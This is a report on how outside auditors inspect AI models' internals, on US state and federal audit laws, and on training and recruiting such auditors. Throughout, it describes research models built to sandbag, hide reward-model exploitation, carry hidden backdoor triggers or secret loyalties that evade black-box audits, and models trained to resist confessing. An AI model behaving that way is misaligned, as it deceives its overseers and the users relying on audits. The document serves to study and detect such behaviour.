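# How many people outside the frontier AI labs can audit a model's internals, and how to train, recruit and keep them

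## What an interpretability audit is and who wants one done outside the labs

An interpretability audit examines an AI model's internal workings as well as its answers to find out whether it has hidden objectives, loyalties or other undisclosed properties. The methods come from mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers examine and alter a neural network's internal computations to learn how it produces its behaviour. Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind among them), employ people who can audit the labs' own models in this way. Consumer groups, other users and some legislators also want people outside the labs to check the models, and in July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require a yearly outside audit of the largest AI developers. *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026), a report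 for the news site Transformer, found too few people with the right skills to run the most demanding schemes now before legislators.

### Weights, activations and access

A language model is a long calculation. Its weights are the numbers set during training, usually billions of them, and they stay the same for every input. Its activations are the intermediate values that the calculation produces on one particular input. The model converts each word or part of a word in a user's question into a list of several thousand numbers and passes the lists through dozens of layers, each of which adjusts them. For example, the activations for the word "headphones" at layer 20 are the numbers in its list after that layer has adjusted them. After the last layer, the model calculates a probability for every possible next word.

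Black-box access means being able to send a model inputs and read its outputs, as any chatbot customer can. White-box access includes the weights and activations, so a person can also record the model's internal computation and change it partway through. Outsiders get white-box access to a closed commercial model only if the developer agrees, but everyone has it for an open-weight model from the day of release, because anyone can download and run the weights. However, developers who publish weights often withhold the training data, which is where one would look first for evidence of what the developer was trying to do.

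### What reading the internals could add

Suppose a consumer organisation suspects that an open-weight assistant steers shoppers towards its developer's own products, such as headphones. It can learn a lot without examining the model's internals. It writes 500 shopping questions, each offering a choice between the developer's headphones and another brand's, and randomly assigns the two brand names to the product descriptions. An assistant with no brand preference would pick the developer's headphones about 250 times, with a standard deviation of about 11. If it picks them 350 times, the organisation has strong evidence of steering. For many purposes it could stop there, because steering costs users money only when it affects the answers.

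A clean result is much weaker evidence than a damning one. The assistant might favour its developer only under some condition that nobody tested, such as when the user has a credit card ready or writes from a particular country. It might also respond differently to questions that look like a test. Even the damning result leaves the cause open, since a model trained on a lot of enthusiastic text about one brand could favour it without anyone having intended that. White-box methods might help to fill these gaps, and four kinds matter most.

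A linear probe is a classifier that works on activations. The auditor collects activations from a few hundred passages about the developer's products and a few hundred about rivals', then fits a formula that tells the two sets apart (multiply each activation by a coefficient, add up the results, and compare the total with a threshold). If the probe then classifies a question that names no brand as being about the developer's products, the model may already be representing the developer's brand before it starts its answer. This result shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it.

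Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in its activations. Suppose an assistant recommends a pair of headphones with probability 0.7 when the description names its developer as the brand, and 0.4 when the same description names a rival. The auditor runs the model on both versions, copying the activations for the brand name from the first run into the second. If the probability in the second run rises from 0.4 towards 0.7, the copied activations contain at least part of what causes the preference. The auditor can then repeat the swap layer by layer to narrow down where that cause is.

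A probe finds only what the auditor thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each list of activations as a sum of a few components, drawn from a dictionary that may hold tens of thousands. People can label some of these components, such as "praise for a product", and an auditor can review the ones active during a recommendation without guessing beforehand what they represent. Many of the others have no clear meaning, and the sum only approximates the original activations.

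The newer tools translate activations into text. Typically, a second language model takes the activations as input and describes them or answers a question about them in ordinary English. This is quick and requires less mathematics from the user. But the second model can produce a fluent description that is wrong, so a careful auditor treats the text as a hypothesis and checks it by patching or by a further test of behaviour.

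In the headphones case, white-box work could find a condition that the 500 questions missed, or show that a brand name is driving the recommendation even though the assistant cites sound quality. It could not establish what the company intended, and finding nothing would not prove that there was nothing to find. Researchers study how far to trust such a search through auditing games, in which one team plants a hidden objective in a model and others try to find it.

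### Demand from users and civil society

The consumer organisation can do an audit with only the weights, a computer big enough to run them and somebody who can interpret the results. It does not need a statute or a contract with the developer. The same applies to other users of open-weight models. A newspaper, a hospital or a government department that has built a service on a downloaded model may want to check the model for unexpected behaviour.

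An audit would give them information. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, argues that audits do not secure accountability by themselves, because others, including civil society and citizen groups, must understand the findings and act on them. This affects the choice of method, since a newspaper reader or a regulator can understand a count of 350 out of 500 without help but would need a patching result explained. A developer who disputes that result will have its own experts, so the auditor has to be able to defend the work as well as do it.

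### Demand from law

Legislators are the other source of demand. Irwin traces audit proposals through California's failed SB 1047 of 2024 and New York's RAISE Act, which lost its audit clause before the governor signed it. Many current proposals rely on independent verification organisations, bodies outside both industry and government that would audit AI developers.

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's AI audit law on 6 July 2026, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and the audit duty begins a year later, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires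 a third party to check each year whether the developer has complied with the act, chiefly by publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risk and following it. Irwin calls this fairly light-touch, since it measures companies against their own promises. Even so, Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, complains that the statute describes "a profession that does not exist".

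The Massachusetts proposal goes further and may not survive. Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, describes its status. The House passed an economic development bill without frontier AI provisions on 8 July, and the Senate passed its own version with them on 24 July. Negotiators from the two chambers have had the bill since 30 July and were still talking on 3 December. Any bill that has not reached the governor before the term ends on 5 January 2027 expires. Lisinski (2026), in *Lower your expectations*, reported that in mid-November the House majority leader did not expect the legislature to finish all 13 bills then outstanding. The bill could also pass without the AI provisions. The audit terms of those provisions appear in *Senate No. 3224* (Massachusetts Senate, 2026), an amendment that Senator Rush offered the day before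 the Senate vote.

U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in July. LegiScan lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Irwin judged in November that it was unlikely to pass this Congress, and it will lapse if it hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January. Support for outside verification would probably continue even if the bill lapsed. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer told Transformer that they are drafting another bill that includes verification organisations, under which the government would do some of the work while those organisations grow. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called for third-party auditing in September.

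| Measure | Developers covered | Work for outsiders | Earliest start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois act (signed) | Over $500 million revenue in the preceding year | Compliance audit every year | 1 January 2028 |
| Massachusetts proposal (in conference) | "Large frontier developers" | Compliance audit every year; evaluation of catastrophic risks at least every 120 days | 1 January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act, lower tier (in committee) | Over $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development, over three years | Compliance audit every year | One year after enactment |
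| FRONTIER Act, upper tier (in committee) | Over $5 billion revenue and at least $10 billion spent on AI development, over three years | Continuing assessment by a licensed verification organisation, with a report at least every six months | One year after the first licence to an organisation able to take the work |

None of these measures necessarily requires anyone to look inside a model. The compliance audits are closest to ordinary corporate auditing, and an auditor could do most of the work with documents, interviews and records of the developer's internal controls. Under all three texts, the auditing body should have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety, but a specialist in black-box testing could supply that expertise. White-box skill becomes useful if a developer has promised in its framework to examine its models' internals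 before release. The auditor then has to judge whether the developer kept that promise, which takes someone who can read an interpretability study critically but not necessarily carry one out.

The Massachusetts risk evaluations leave more room for white-box work. Evaluators would get access to the developer's "most capable frontier models" and could question the company, but that access might only mean being able to send prompts. Under the federal FRONTIER Act, an organisation applying for a licence would propose its own methods, and could lose the licence if the technology made them obsolete. White-box work could therefore be included because the auditor chooses it, or because later regulation requires it. Both bills would also let specialists do part of the job. The Massachusetts bill would let several third parties divide an evaluation among them, and the FRONTIER Act would let a licensed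 organisation subcontract. A small interpretability group could test for hidden objectives while others assess biological weapons risks.

The security clauses in both states are a practical obstacle, because a developer could restrict copying and note-taking, forbid the removal of materials and require the auditor to work on its premises. An accountant can work under those terms, but white-box work involves recording large quantities of activations and running new experiments on them. The auditor would have to do this on the developer's machines, with whatever tools the developer allowed. The FRONTIER Act is somewhat better for licensed assessors, because security restrictions must be narrowly tailored and the assessor must report any material limit on access.

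In January 2026, Miles Brundage and colleagues published *Frontier AI Auditing* for the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that designs standards for audits. The paper defines frontier AI auditing as third parties using deep and secure access to non-public information to verify developers' safety and security claims and to evaluate their systems and practices against relevant standards. It proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which range from an audit of limited duration to continuous verification designed to hold up even against deception. The levels rank audits by how much confidence they can justify, not by technique, but the case for reading a model's internals gets stronger towards the top, where an auditor can no longer take documents and answers at face value.

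None of these measures would cover the headphones case. The Illinois and federal texts define catastrophic risk as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, and a slanted product recommendation falls far below that threshold. The Massachusetts text comes closest, with a clause under which the attorney general would explore licensing evaluators for lesser harms. For the foreseeable future, the consumer organisation will have to find and pay its own auditor, quite possibly in competition with the firms that these laws create.

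### Who counts as outside

An interpretability audit needs a practitioner, someone who can choose, run and correctly interpret white-box methods without supervision. An outside auditor is a practitioner who does audits and does not work for a frontier lab. Most work, or could work, in universities, nonprofits and public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, and a few are independent. Companies that sell interpretability tools and services are also outside the labs, but they should be counted separately because they can offer commercial salaries and shares, and their customers may include the developers whose models need auditing.

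Employment is a loose test of independence, because a researcher who left a lab last month and hopes to go back would pass it. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) questions the independence of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations that published an open letter calling for evaluators who are "meaningfully independent". He finds that the organisations have board members in common, that they rely on money from effective altruism (a philanthropic movement, part of which funds work on existential risk), and that people in them have worked at the labs. The chief executive of one organisation he examines, Guidelight, was formerly OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser. These connections do not show that anyone has distorted a finding. The field is also so small that a rule strict enough to exclude people with such connections would exclude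 a good share of those who know how to do the work.

The legal texts define an auditor's independence differently. Illinois forbids the auditor and the developer from holding a financial interest in each other but lets the developer pay for the audit. Massachusetts would rule out any financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and require the auditor to certify its funding and recent engagements to the attorney general. The FRONTIER Act would require a licensed organisation to show that it is independent of the AI industry as a whole and to examine its own staff and leadership for ties to the industry. An interpretability company with a lab among its clients might qualify in Illinois but not under the federal bill. The number of people who can do the work and are not on a lab's payroll is therefore an upper limit on how many any of these laws would allow to sign a report.

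## What a competent audit demands of the people who run it

Suppose the consumer organisation has downloaded the assistant and is looking for someone to examine it. An interview would quickly show whether a candidate can explain a linear probe or activation patching, but it is much harder to tell whether they can draw the right conclusion from a mass of odd results. Capable people often fail at this when they investigate models for which the right answer is known.

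### How human auditors have done

In an early auditing game that Anthropic ran in 2025, four teams of people investigated a model that the company had trained to exploit biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training, and to hide this. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes the model and provides a replica for testing auditing methods. The game included no models without a planted flaw, so it did not test whether the teams would wrongly flag one.

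*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes the UK's version, which added that risk. The AI Security Institute drew two teams of three or four people from its own staff. One team prepared five models for the final and rigged two of them to score below their real ability on some tests unless a hidden signal appeared in the input. The other three were clean, but two had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives or switching into Greek partway through an answer. The other team, the auditors, had to give a probability that each model was underperforming.

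| Round | Time allowed | Methods open to the auditors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial, five simple models | 40 person-hours | Reading transcripts, prompting | Caught one of two rigged models; no false alarms |
| Final, first phase | 160 person-hours | The same, plus linear probes for deception | Right about 1 model of 5 |
| Final, second phase | 80 person-hours | Retraining the models as well | Right about 2 models of 5 |

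In the first phase of the final, the auditors did worse than random guessing. They were confident that only one model, Cedar, was fit to deploy, but Cedar was rigged. They also put the probability that each clean model was underperforming above 90%, though the scoring rules rewarded extreme probabilities and may have led them to exaggerate. They corrected their mistake about Cedar after retraining it on a single correct answer from a test, which raised its score on that test much more than they would have expected for a clean model. Ten models and one team of auditors are too few to estimate an error rate, as Taylor and colleagues acknowledge.

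The trading firm Jane Street ran a public test in early 2026. It trained a hidden behaviour into each of three copies of DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model with 671 billion weights, and into a warm-up model about a hundredth of that size. Entrants could download all the weights, question the large models through an online service, and use the same service to record those models' activations. According to the firm's tally, relayed in *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* (Kruger, 2026), about 15 of roughly 100 entrants solved the warm-up, three fully solved the first large model, and nobody identified the hidden behaviour of the other two. These rates are weak evidence of how professionals would do, but several entrants published detailed accounts of their work, including their mistakes.

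### The headphones audit, from suspicion to report

The auditor must first turn the suspicion into claims that evidence could disprove. The assistant might always prefer the developer's headphones, prefer them only when the user seems ready to buy, or just repeat the enthusiasm of web text about a popular brand. Each claim implies different results, and an auditor who writes these down before testing is less likely to read everything as support for a favourite explanation. This work requires knowing how companies train models and how ordinary models behave.

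The consumer organisation has an advantage at this stage because it already knows whom the model might favour. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained models to push users towards extreme harmful actions that favoured a particular politician, but only under narrow conditions. Black-box audits did better when the auditor knew which politician to look for, but they still missed most cases. Monitoring the training data identified the examples that produced the loyalty, but an auditor of an open-weight model usually lacks those data.

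A wrong expectation can mislead auditors as much as a missing hypothesis. One clean model in the institute's game was a copy of the small model the auditors already had as a trusted reference, padded with layers that did nothing. It looked like a larger model, so the auditors expected it to perform better and found its ordinary mistakes suspicious. They ended up 95% sure it was underperforming.

The shopping questions call for experimental design and statistics. Suppose the auditor tries 100 conditions, such as the user's country or a mention of a credit card, and flags any result that would arise by luck less than 5% of the time. About five conditions will look suspicious even if the assistant has no preference at all. A careful auditor reruns those five on fresh questions before reporting any of them.

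Controls matter just as much. In *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, an entrant describes finding that the first large model wrote insecure login code when its instructions began with "Current year: 2025." The years 2020 and 2030 and the word "Hello." had the same effect, while 2026 did not, which counts against sabotage set to begin on a date. The entrant's best lead on the second model failed when the first model responded to it in the same way. In the headphones case, the equivalent check is to put the same questions to other companies' assistants. If they favour the brand too, its general popularity is the more likely explanation.

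The auditor then decides which white-box methods, if any, are worth the effort. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with planted behaviours and had an AI auditor investigate them with different tools. The AI auditor identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the model, and in 58.0% with the best tool. That tool was a black-box one that used a second model to write varied openings for the target to continue. White-box tools helped with some models, but sparse autoencoders added little on any type of model. Self-promotion, the planted behaviour closest to the headphones case, often showed up in ordinary conversation. A human auditor might get more out of the same tools, but these results are a good reason to exhaust the easier methods first.

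Each white-box method also needs something that the auditor may not have. A sparse autoencoder has to be trained for the specific model, and the institute's auditors didn't use them because training one for each model would have taken too long. A probe needs labelled examples that resemble what the auditor is looking for. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, written by a team of two, reports that a general-purpose deception probe scored made-up triggers about as highly as real ones in the Jane Street test.

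Several entrants had more success comparing the altered weights with the originals. For each weight, the auditor takes the difference between the two versions and exaggerates it:

new weight = original + α × (altered − original)

Setting α to 1 gives back the altered model, and a larger α magnifies whatever the extra training changed. *looking for backdoors in jane street llms 1*, by an astrophysicist who was new to the field, reports that the warm-up model began to write out the golden ratio in words when α was about 5. This was the model's hidden behaviour. An auditor could try the same method on the shopping assistant if the developer had also published an earlier version of the model. But the difference between the two versions would include everything the model had learned about being an assistant, so a slant towards headphones could easily be missed.

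Running the chosen method is mostly an engineering job. A model with 7 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 14 gigabytes and fits on one good graphics processor. DeepSeek-V3 takes up about 671 gigabytes even at one byte per weight, so an auditor has to rent a cluster and split the model across it. Small mistakes can look like findings. For example, the model may split the developer's brand name into three pieces and the rival's into two. Every later word then sits in a different position in the two runs, and an auditor who copies activations by position will put them in the wrong places. The copied activations have no effect, and the auditor wrongly concludes that the brand name doesn't matter.

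Slow engineering can also make an audit fail. The second rigged model in the institute's final underperformed only on hacking exercises that required it to use software tools. The auditors ran out of time to set up retraining on those exercises and judged the model clean. When the researchers did the retraining after the game, the model's score rose by about 35 percentage points, which they believe would have convinced the auditors.

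An auditor should try to disprove each finding. Suppose a probe detects the developer's brand in a question that names no brand. The probe may have learned to recognise talk of noise cancellation, which happened to be common in the passages about the developer's products. A weak auditor would miss this and report that the probe had found why the assistant recommends those products. Patching would test for a cause, but it needs its own control. If replacing a rival's activations with those for the developer's brand raises the recommendation from 0.4 to 0.7, the auditor should also try the activations for a third brand. If those raise it to 0.7 as well, the assistant is biased against the rival rather than towards its developer.

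Kruger's entry shows how convincing a wrong explanation can be before anyone refutes it. After six weeks he announced that he had solved all three large models, giving a trigger phrase for each and tables of evidence, and another participant replied that Kruger had completely solved the challenge. Jane Street's results, published in May, showed that he was wrong on all three, and he said so publicly. His main evidence was that the models would write "I hate you" a hundred times when given the supposed triggers. He now attributes this to ordinary role-play, which more rigorous controls would have exposed. The first model's actual behaviour was to play Conway's Game of Life, a simulation on a grid of cells, whenever it received a grid of full stops and capital Os. His analysis of the weights had turned up many full stops and Os, but he had filtered them out as noise because "October" looked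 more like a clue.

The two-person team was more careful but also reached the wrong answer on that model. It concluded that the hidden behaviour was to repeat the letters "ODE", and found a string of text that triggered it. As a sensible control, it then searched for strings that would produce one model's supposed output in another model or in the original DeepSeek-V3. Those searches largely failed, which made the team more confident. This showed that such a search would not succeed on just any model, but it could not rule out that the team had found a side effect of the training and missed the planted behaviour, which is apparently what happened. The team did say that it was less sure about this model than about the third.

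Too much doubt can do just as much harm. In the first phase of the institute's final, the deception probes correctly gave Cedar high scores across many tests. The auditors had checked the probes on held-out examples and by instructing models to underperform, but they still weren't sure what the probes were detecting, so they relied on the transcripts and prompting experiments, which misled them. Later analysis suggested that examining more closely which words triggered the probes would have justified more confidence, though not certainty. The same checks correctly led the auditors to discard the probes for the other rigged model. Knowing which instrument to trust when two disagree is probably the hardest of these skills, and tutorials on linear probes don't teach it.

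The last step is writing the report. The institute's auditors could win only if a referee scored the evidence for each accusation at least 4 out of 7 for legibility. A report on the headphones has to satisfy the developer's own experts, who are less friendly readers. It should give the questions, the code, the number of conditions tried and the explanations the auditor could not rule out. If the auditor found nothing, the list of conditions matters even more, because it is all the organisation can honestly tell its members.

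### Person-hours per audit

The institute's game is the best basis here for a budget, though a weak one. The auditors had 240 person-hours for the five models in the final, or 48 per model. A single audit would take more than 48 hours, because much of what they built for one model also served for the others, and 240 is a reasonable upper figure. These hours exclude preparation, which the auditors could do before the clock started, and the work of making a report fit for publication. If those additions double the total, an audit of one open-weight model on one narrow question takes roughly 100 to 500 person-hours, or two and a half weeks to three months of one person's full-time work, before any further savings from AI agents.

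The doubling is a guess, and the hours come from one team that got most of its answers wrong and reflect the time the rules allowed rather than the time the task required. In the Jane Street accounts, people worked for weeks rather than hours, with no simple relation between effort and success. Kruger spent six weeks of evenings and weekends without finding a correct answer. The astrophysicist spent most of a month on activations and prompts, switched to comparing weights on the last day, and found the Game of Life. The bottom of the range could also be much lower. If 350 of the 500 answers to the shopping questions show a preference that other companies' assistants lack, the organisation may have all it needs within a week.

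### Researchers, engineers and the size of the team

Frontier labs hire separately for the two main skills, research and engineering. In its job advertisement *Research Scientist, Interpretability*, Anthropic asks for a strong record of research in any field, some work on interpretability, and a liking for writing up results, even null ones. For *Research Engineer, Interpretability*, it wants five to ten or more years of building software and requires no research experience. The engineer builds the systems that extract activations, sometimes by the petabyte, and alter them mid-calculation. The second advertisement mentions safety audits "with real deadlines" and describes engineering as a bottleneck. The two jobs overlap, since everyone on the research team writes code.

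An outside auditor usually needs less engineering skill than a lab would want. Labs need people who can work in a large codebase shared with hundreds of colleagues, whereas a university group can do a lot with standard interpretability software and a modest-sized model. If the shopping assistant has 7 billion weights, a researcher who programs competently could do the whole audit, but if it has 671 billion, the organisation would want an engineer as well.

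An organisation that can afford only one person should put research judgement first. Kruger had rented clusters of eight data-centre processors, a searchable database of more than 5,000 test results and a panel of five AI models to debate strategy. None of this revealed that his hypothesis was wrong. The astrophysicist had far less equipment and asked a chatbot to look for patterns in the suspicious tokens. The astrophysicist then tried the resulting grid on another of the models, which could not make sense of it, and varied the format until the behaviour stopped. These tests were the useful part, and they came from research habits that someone can bring from another science.

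Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports the views of Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo thinks an audit team must be much bigger and match the development team role for role, because auditors can't audit a role that their own team lacks. He also thinks auditors need access to people above all, since a million documents can be as little help as none.

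For an audit of a company, this is largely right. Someone who has never assembled training data will struggle to judge whether a developer screened its data properly, and the compliance audits in Illinois will raise many such questions. It is less persuasive for a narrow question about one model. A beginner working alone found what Jane Street had hidden in a model with 671 billion weights. The institute's three or four auditors lost, but Taylor and colleagues attribute that mainly to misleading methods and lack of time, and it is hard to see which missing specialist would have helped. For the headphones, a sensible minimum would be two people, one to make the finding and one to try to refute it, plus a few days from someone who knows how shops and manufacturers sell headphones.

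Chiodo's point about access to people still applies here. The consumer organisation can't interview the developer's staff, so its auditors should examine only whether the assistant favours the brand and under what conditions, and leave aside how the preference arose.

### Testing an auditor before hiring one

A professional certificate normally shows that its holder can work to an agreed standard. Krywko reported in September 2026 that there is no standard for what a rigorous audit of a frontier model involves. Until there is one, an employer who sees a certificate in AI auditing should ask whether the holder had to find anything in a model to earn it.

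Blind tests could do this job better. The examiner, who knows the right answers, gives candidates several models, some with a planted objective and some without. MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* describes a contest that opened in 2023 and worked much like this. Entrants had to find four hidden behaviours, known as trojans, by any method and submit code that reproduced their results. Of the five successful entries, two found all four trojans, two found three and one found one. The institute's rules for winning, which would also suit an examination, required auditors to rate every rigged model at least 90% likely to be rigged, rate every clean one no more than 50% likely, and give legible evidence for each accusation.

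For the headphones job, an examiner could make six versions of an open-weight model. Some would favour an invented brand, but only when the user mentions a credit card. The others would have a harmless quirk, such as enthusiasm for every kind of headphone. If candidates don't know how many versions are rigged, one who guesses at random has a 1 in 64 chance of getting all six right. But an auditor who is right about each model 80% of the time would get all six right only 26% of the time (0.8⁶), so a perfect score is too strict a pass mark. The test would also take each candidate about seven weeks, at the institute's 48 hours per model.

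Employers will want something shorter. They could use two models, or give the candidate a finished audit with a serious flaw and ask what is wrong. Kruger's original post would be good material, since it has already persuaded one knowledgeable reader. AuditBench offers ready-made models, but Sheshadri and colleagues have also published the training data, so a candidate might recognise the answers. An examiner would do better to make new models with their released methods.

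The method used to train the behaviour into the model would largely determine how hard the test is. With its best tool, the AI auditor in AuditBench was right in more than 80% of runs on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. The tool helped much less with models trained on example conversations, and hardly at all when those models had also had the stronger of two kinds of training against confessing. A pass therefore means little unless the examiner also reports how the model was trained to have the behaviour.

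Passing a test on planted behaviours also doesn't guarantee that an auditor can find behaviours that arise by accident. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether a tool's advantage on planted behaviours carries over to natural ones, and the same doubt applies to people. Tests may also be easier than auditing a dishonest developer. The institute barred its rigging team from training models specifically to defeat white-box detectors, but nothing would stop a company from doing so.

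An auditor's accusations will also be less reliable in real audits than in an examination. Suppose an auditor catches 90% of rigged models and wrongly accuses 10% of clean ones. If half the models in the examination are rigged, 90% of the auditor's accusations will be correct. If only one commercial assistant in a hundred secretly favours its developer, and the auditor checks them all, only about 8% of the accusations will be correct. The consumer organisation's accusation is more likely to be correct because it starts from a specific suspicion, but it should still have a second person reproduce the result before it names the company.

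## How long it takes to train an auditor

A good programmer would probably need seven to eleven months of full-time training to audit a model without supervision. A PhD student in machine learning might need five or six months, and a beginner one to two years. Nobody has measured these times, because no training programme seems to end with a test on models that may or may not have a planted objective. The estimates for the early stages are based on one experienced mentor's advice and on surveys of people who took a course, and the estimate for the last stage is mostly a guess.

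### The first two months

Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, has mentored about 50 people in four years, according to an interview by the careers advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. As of September 2025, he advised newcomers to train in three stages. He assumes they already know basic Python and a little machine learning.

The first stage covers the basics and should last no more than a month, or about 200 hours. The learner programs a small language model from scratch, gets comfortable with vectors and matrices, and learns to use a software library for recording and altering activations. By the end, they should be able to write code for linear probes and activation patching on a small model, and to use a sparse autoencoder that someone else has trained. They can look things up, provided they can explain correctly how each method works. Nanda sets a time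 limit because people from academia often read papers for months before they write any code.

One of his exercises illustrates the level. The learner has a chatbot write 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones, runs a small model on all of them, and records the activations at a middle layer. Subtracting the sad average from the happy average gives a list of numbers called a steering vector. Adding this vector to the activations while the model is writing should make its answers more cheerful.

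The learner then spends two to four weeks on throwaway projects lasting one to five days each. They might repeat a published result on a different model, or try to extract a secret word that researchers have trained a model to conceal. After each project they spend at least an hour working out what went wrong. The projects don't need to be original, and Nanda tells learners not to worry yet about choosing good ones.

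After that, the learner works in sprints of one to two weeks. At the end of each sprint they drop the project unless it is going very well, and eventually one grows into a full research project. A full-time learner would reach this third stage after about six to eight weeks. Nanda doesn't say when this stage ends, and his time limits are a mentor's judgement, without data on how many learners keep to them.

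### Why doubt takes longer to learn than code

Nanda sorts research skills by how long it takes to discover a mistake. Someone who writes faulty code usually knows within minutes or hours. Someone who misunderstands a concept, or gets stuck while exploring, may need days to notice. It takes weeks to learn whether an experiment was worth running or a project worth continuing, and months to learn whether a research idea was any good. He tells learners to start with the skills that give the fastest feedback, since they can practise those most often.

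Nanda classes noticing that a result doesn't support the conclusion drawn from it as a slow skill. It is an important part of reading the result of a single experiment, which otherwise looks like one of these fast skills. Suppose a trainee's probe separates passages about the developer's headphones from passages about rivals' headphones with 95% accuracy, and the trainee concludes that the assistant has learned something special about its developer's brand. Faulty code often crashes, but nothing in this experiment will alert the trainee to the faulty conclusion.

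A more experienced auditor would run the same probe on a copy of the model with random weights. The probe might do almost as well there, because even an untrained network's activations depend on the words in its input, including the brand name. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) warns that this problem is widespread, and that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can all produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to predict the people's emotions, because it didn't correct for the number of comparisons.

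Nanda has often seen new researchers become strongly convinced of an idea well before they can recognise a bad one. He adds that most true results are dull, so an exciting result is more likely than usual to be false. Trusting such results too readily is a particular hazard in auditing, where an exciting result is usually an accusation against somebody.

Kruger didn't learn that his Jane Street solutions were wrong until the firm published its results. An auditor who wrongly accuses the maker of a shopping assistant might never find out, since the company would deny the charge whether or not it was true. The obvious remedy is to practise on models for which someone else knows the answer. The trainee writes down a verdict and learns the same day whether it was right. This makes the skill somewhat faster to learn, although each practice audit still takes days.

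### What the ARENA surveys show

ARENA is a five-week course in London on machine-learning engineering for AI safety. It starts with an optional week on neural networks, then spends a week each on interpretability, reinforcement learning (training by reward), evaluations and a project of the participant's choice. Participants rate their own skills out of 10 before the course and again on the last day, three weeks after the interpretability week ends.

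| | ARENA 6.0 (Sept–Oct 2025) | ARENA 7.0 (Jan–Feb 2026) | ARENA 8.0 (May–June 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants who finished | 27 | 29 | 26 |
| Competence in interpretability | 3.7 to 6.1 | 3.7 to 7.0 | 3.7 to about 6.4 |
| Confidence in identifying circuits | 4.2 to 7.9 | 4.2 to 8.7 | 4.3 to 7.9 |
| Estimated time to learn the interpretability week's material alone | 3.5 weeks | 3.2 weeks | 2.4 weeks |

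The last row helps with planning a timetable. Participants in ARENA 8.0 thought the neural-network week would have taken them another 2.6 weeks alone, so the two weeks together replaced about five weeks of private study. That is close to Nanda's limit of a month, but the figures aren't independent because he sends learners to ARENA's exercises. The estimate also leaves out people who would never have finished alone. One participant said the main benefit was "the structure and motivation for it to actually happen".

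The ratings show that people felt much more capable, and they had probably learned a lot. But high self-ratings don't show that anyone can audit a model. Kruger would presumably have rated himself highly on the day he announced his solutions. ARENA's reports on the sixth and seventh courses say that beginners became "competent practitioners", which goes well beyond what a survey can establish.

These figures warrant caution. The sixth and seventh courses had essentially the same structure, and both groups started at 3.7, but one finished at 6.1 and the other at 7.0. That 0.9-point difference is large compared with a total gain of about three points. In the eighth course, average confidence in identifying circuits rose by 3.6 points, even though some participants reported that they and others had got through only about half the interpretability material.

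ARENA has tried to check for bias by asking people afterwards how accurate their first ratings were. In the eighth course, most said theirs had been about right, a sizeable minority thought they had rated themselves too low, and two thought too high. This is a sensible check on the first ratings, but it doesn't test the final ones, because people who overrate themselves on the last day have had no chance to discover it.

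There is also no comparison group. ARENA selects applicants with a coding test and interviews, and people keen enough to pass would probably have learned something in five weeks without the course. A fairer test would have participants audit a few small models on the first day, some with a planted behaviour and some without, and different models on the last day. Applicants who narrowly missed a place could do the same audits. The difference between the two groups' improvements would be a much better estimate of what the course teaches.

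Even a perfect measure of circuit identification would give an employer only part of the answer. A circuit is the set of components in a network that together carry out a task, such as working out which of two people in a sentence received a gift. Tracing one is good practice in patching, but Nanda thinks this kind of analysis was fashionable for a time and that finding a circuit is no longer enough by itself. An auditor of the shopping assistant would first have to decide whether the assistant has any preference to trace.

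### What a fellowship and a doctorate add

After learning the basics, a learner needs a long project and someone to criticise it. MATS, a 12-week mentored research fellowship in AI safety with sites in Berkeley and London, provides both. Fellows work full time towards a paper and meet a more experienced researcher about once a week. Nanda, one of the mentors, reports that people completely new to interpretability often publish a paper at a top conference after a few months with him.

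This is the best available evidence that a capable person can get from the basics to publishable research in well under a year. But it comes from a mentor describing his own fellows, and he says "often" without giving a rate. Many people want to work with him, so he can choose unusually able fellows. He also says that a fellow's experience varies wildly with the quality of the mentor, and that many mentors are not great researchers themselves.

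A good mentor speeds up training by supplying the skills that are slow to learn. The mentor can suggest a question worth asking, point out a missing control, and insist on dropping a project that isn't working. Nanda was surprised by how much difference a weekly meeting made. But this help makes it harder to judge the trainee by the resulting paper. If the mentor noticed that the first explanation was wrong, the paper will be sound even if the trainee would have missed the error. An unsupervised auditor won't have that help, so an employer should ask the mentor which of them found the mistakes.

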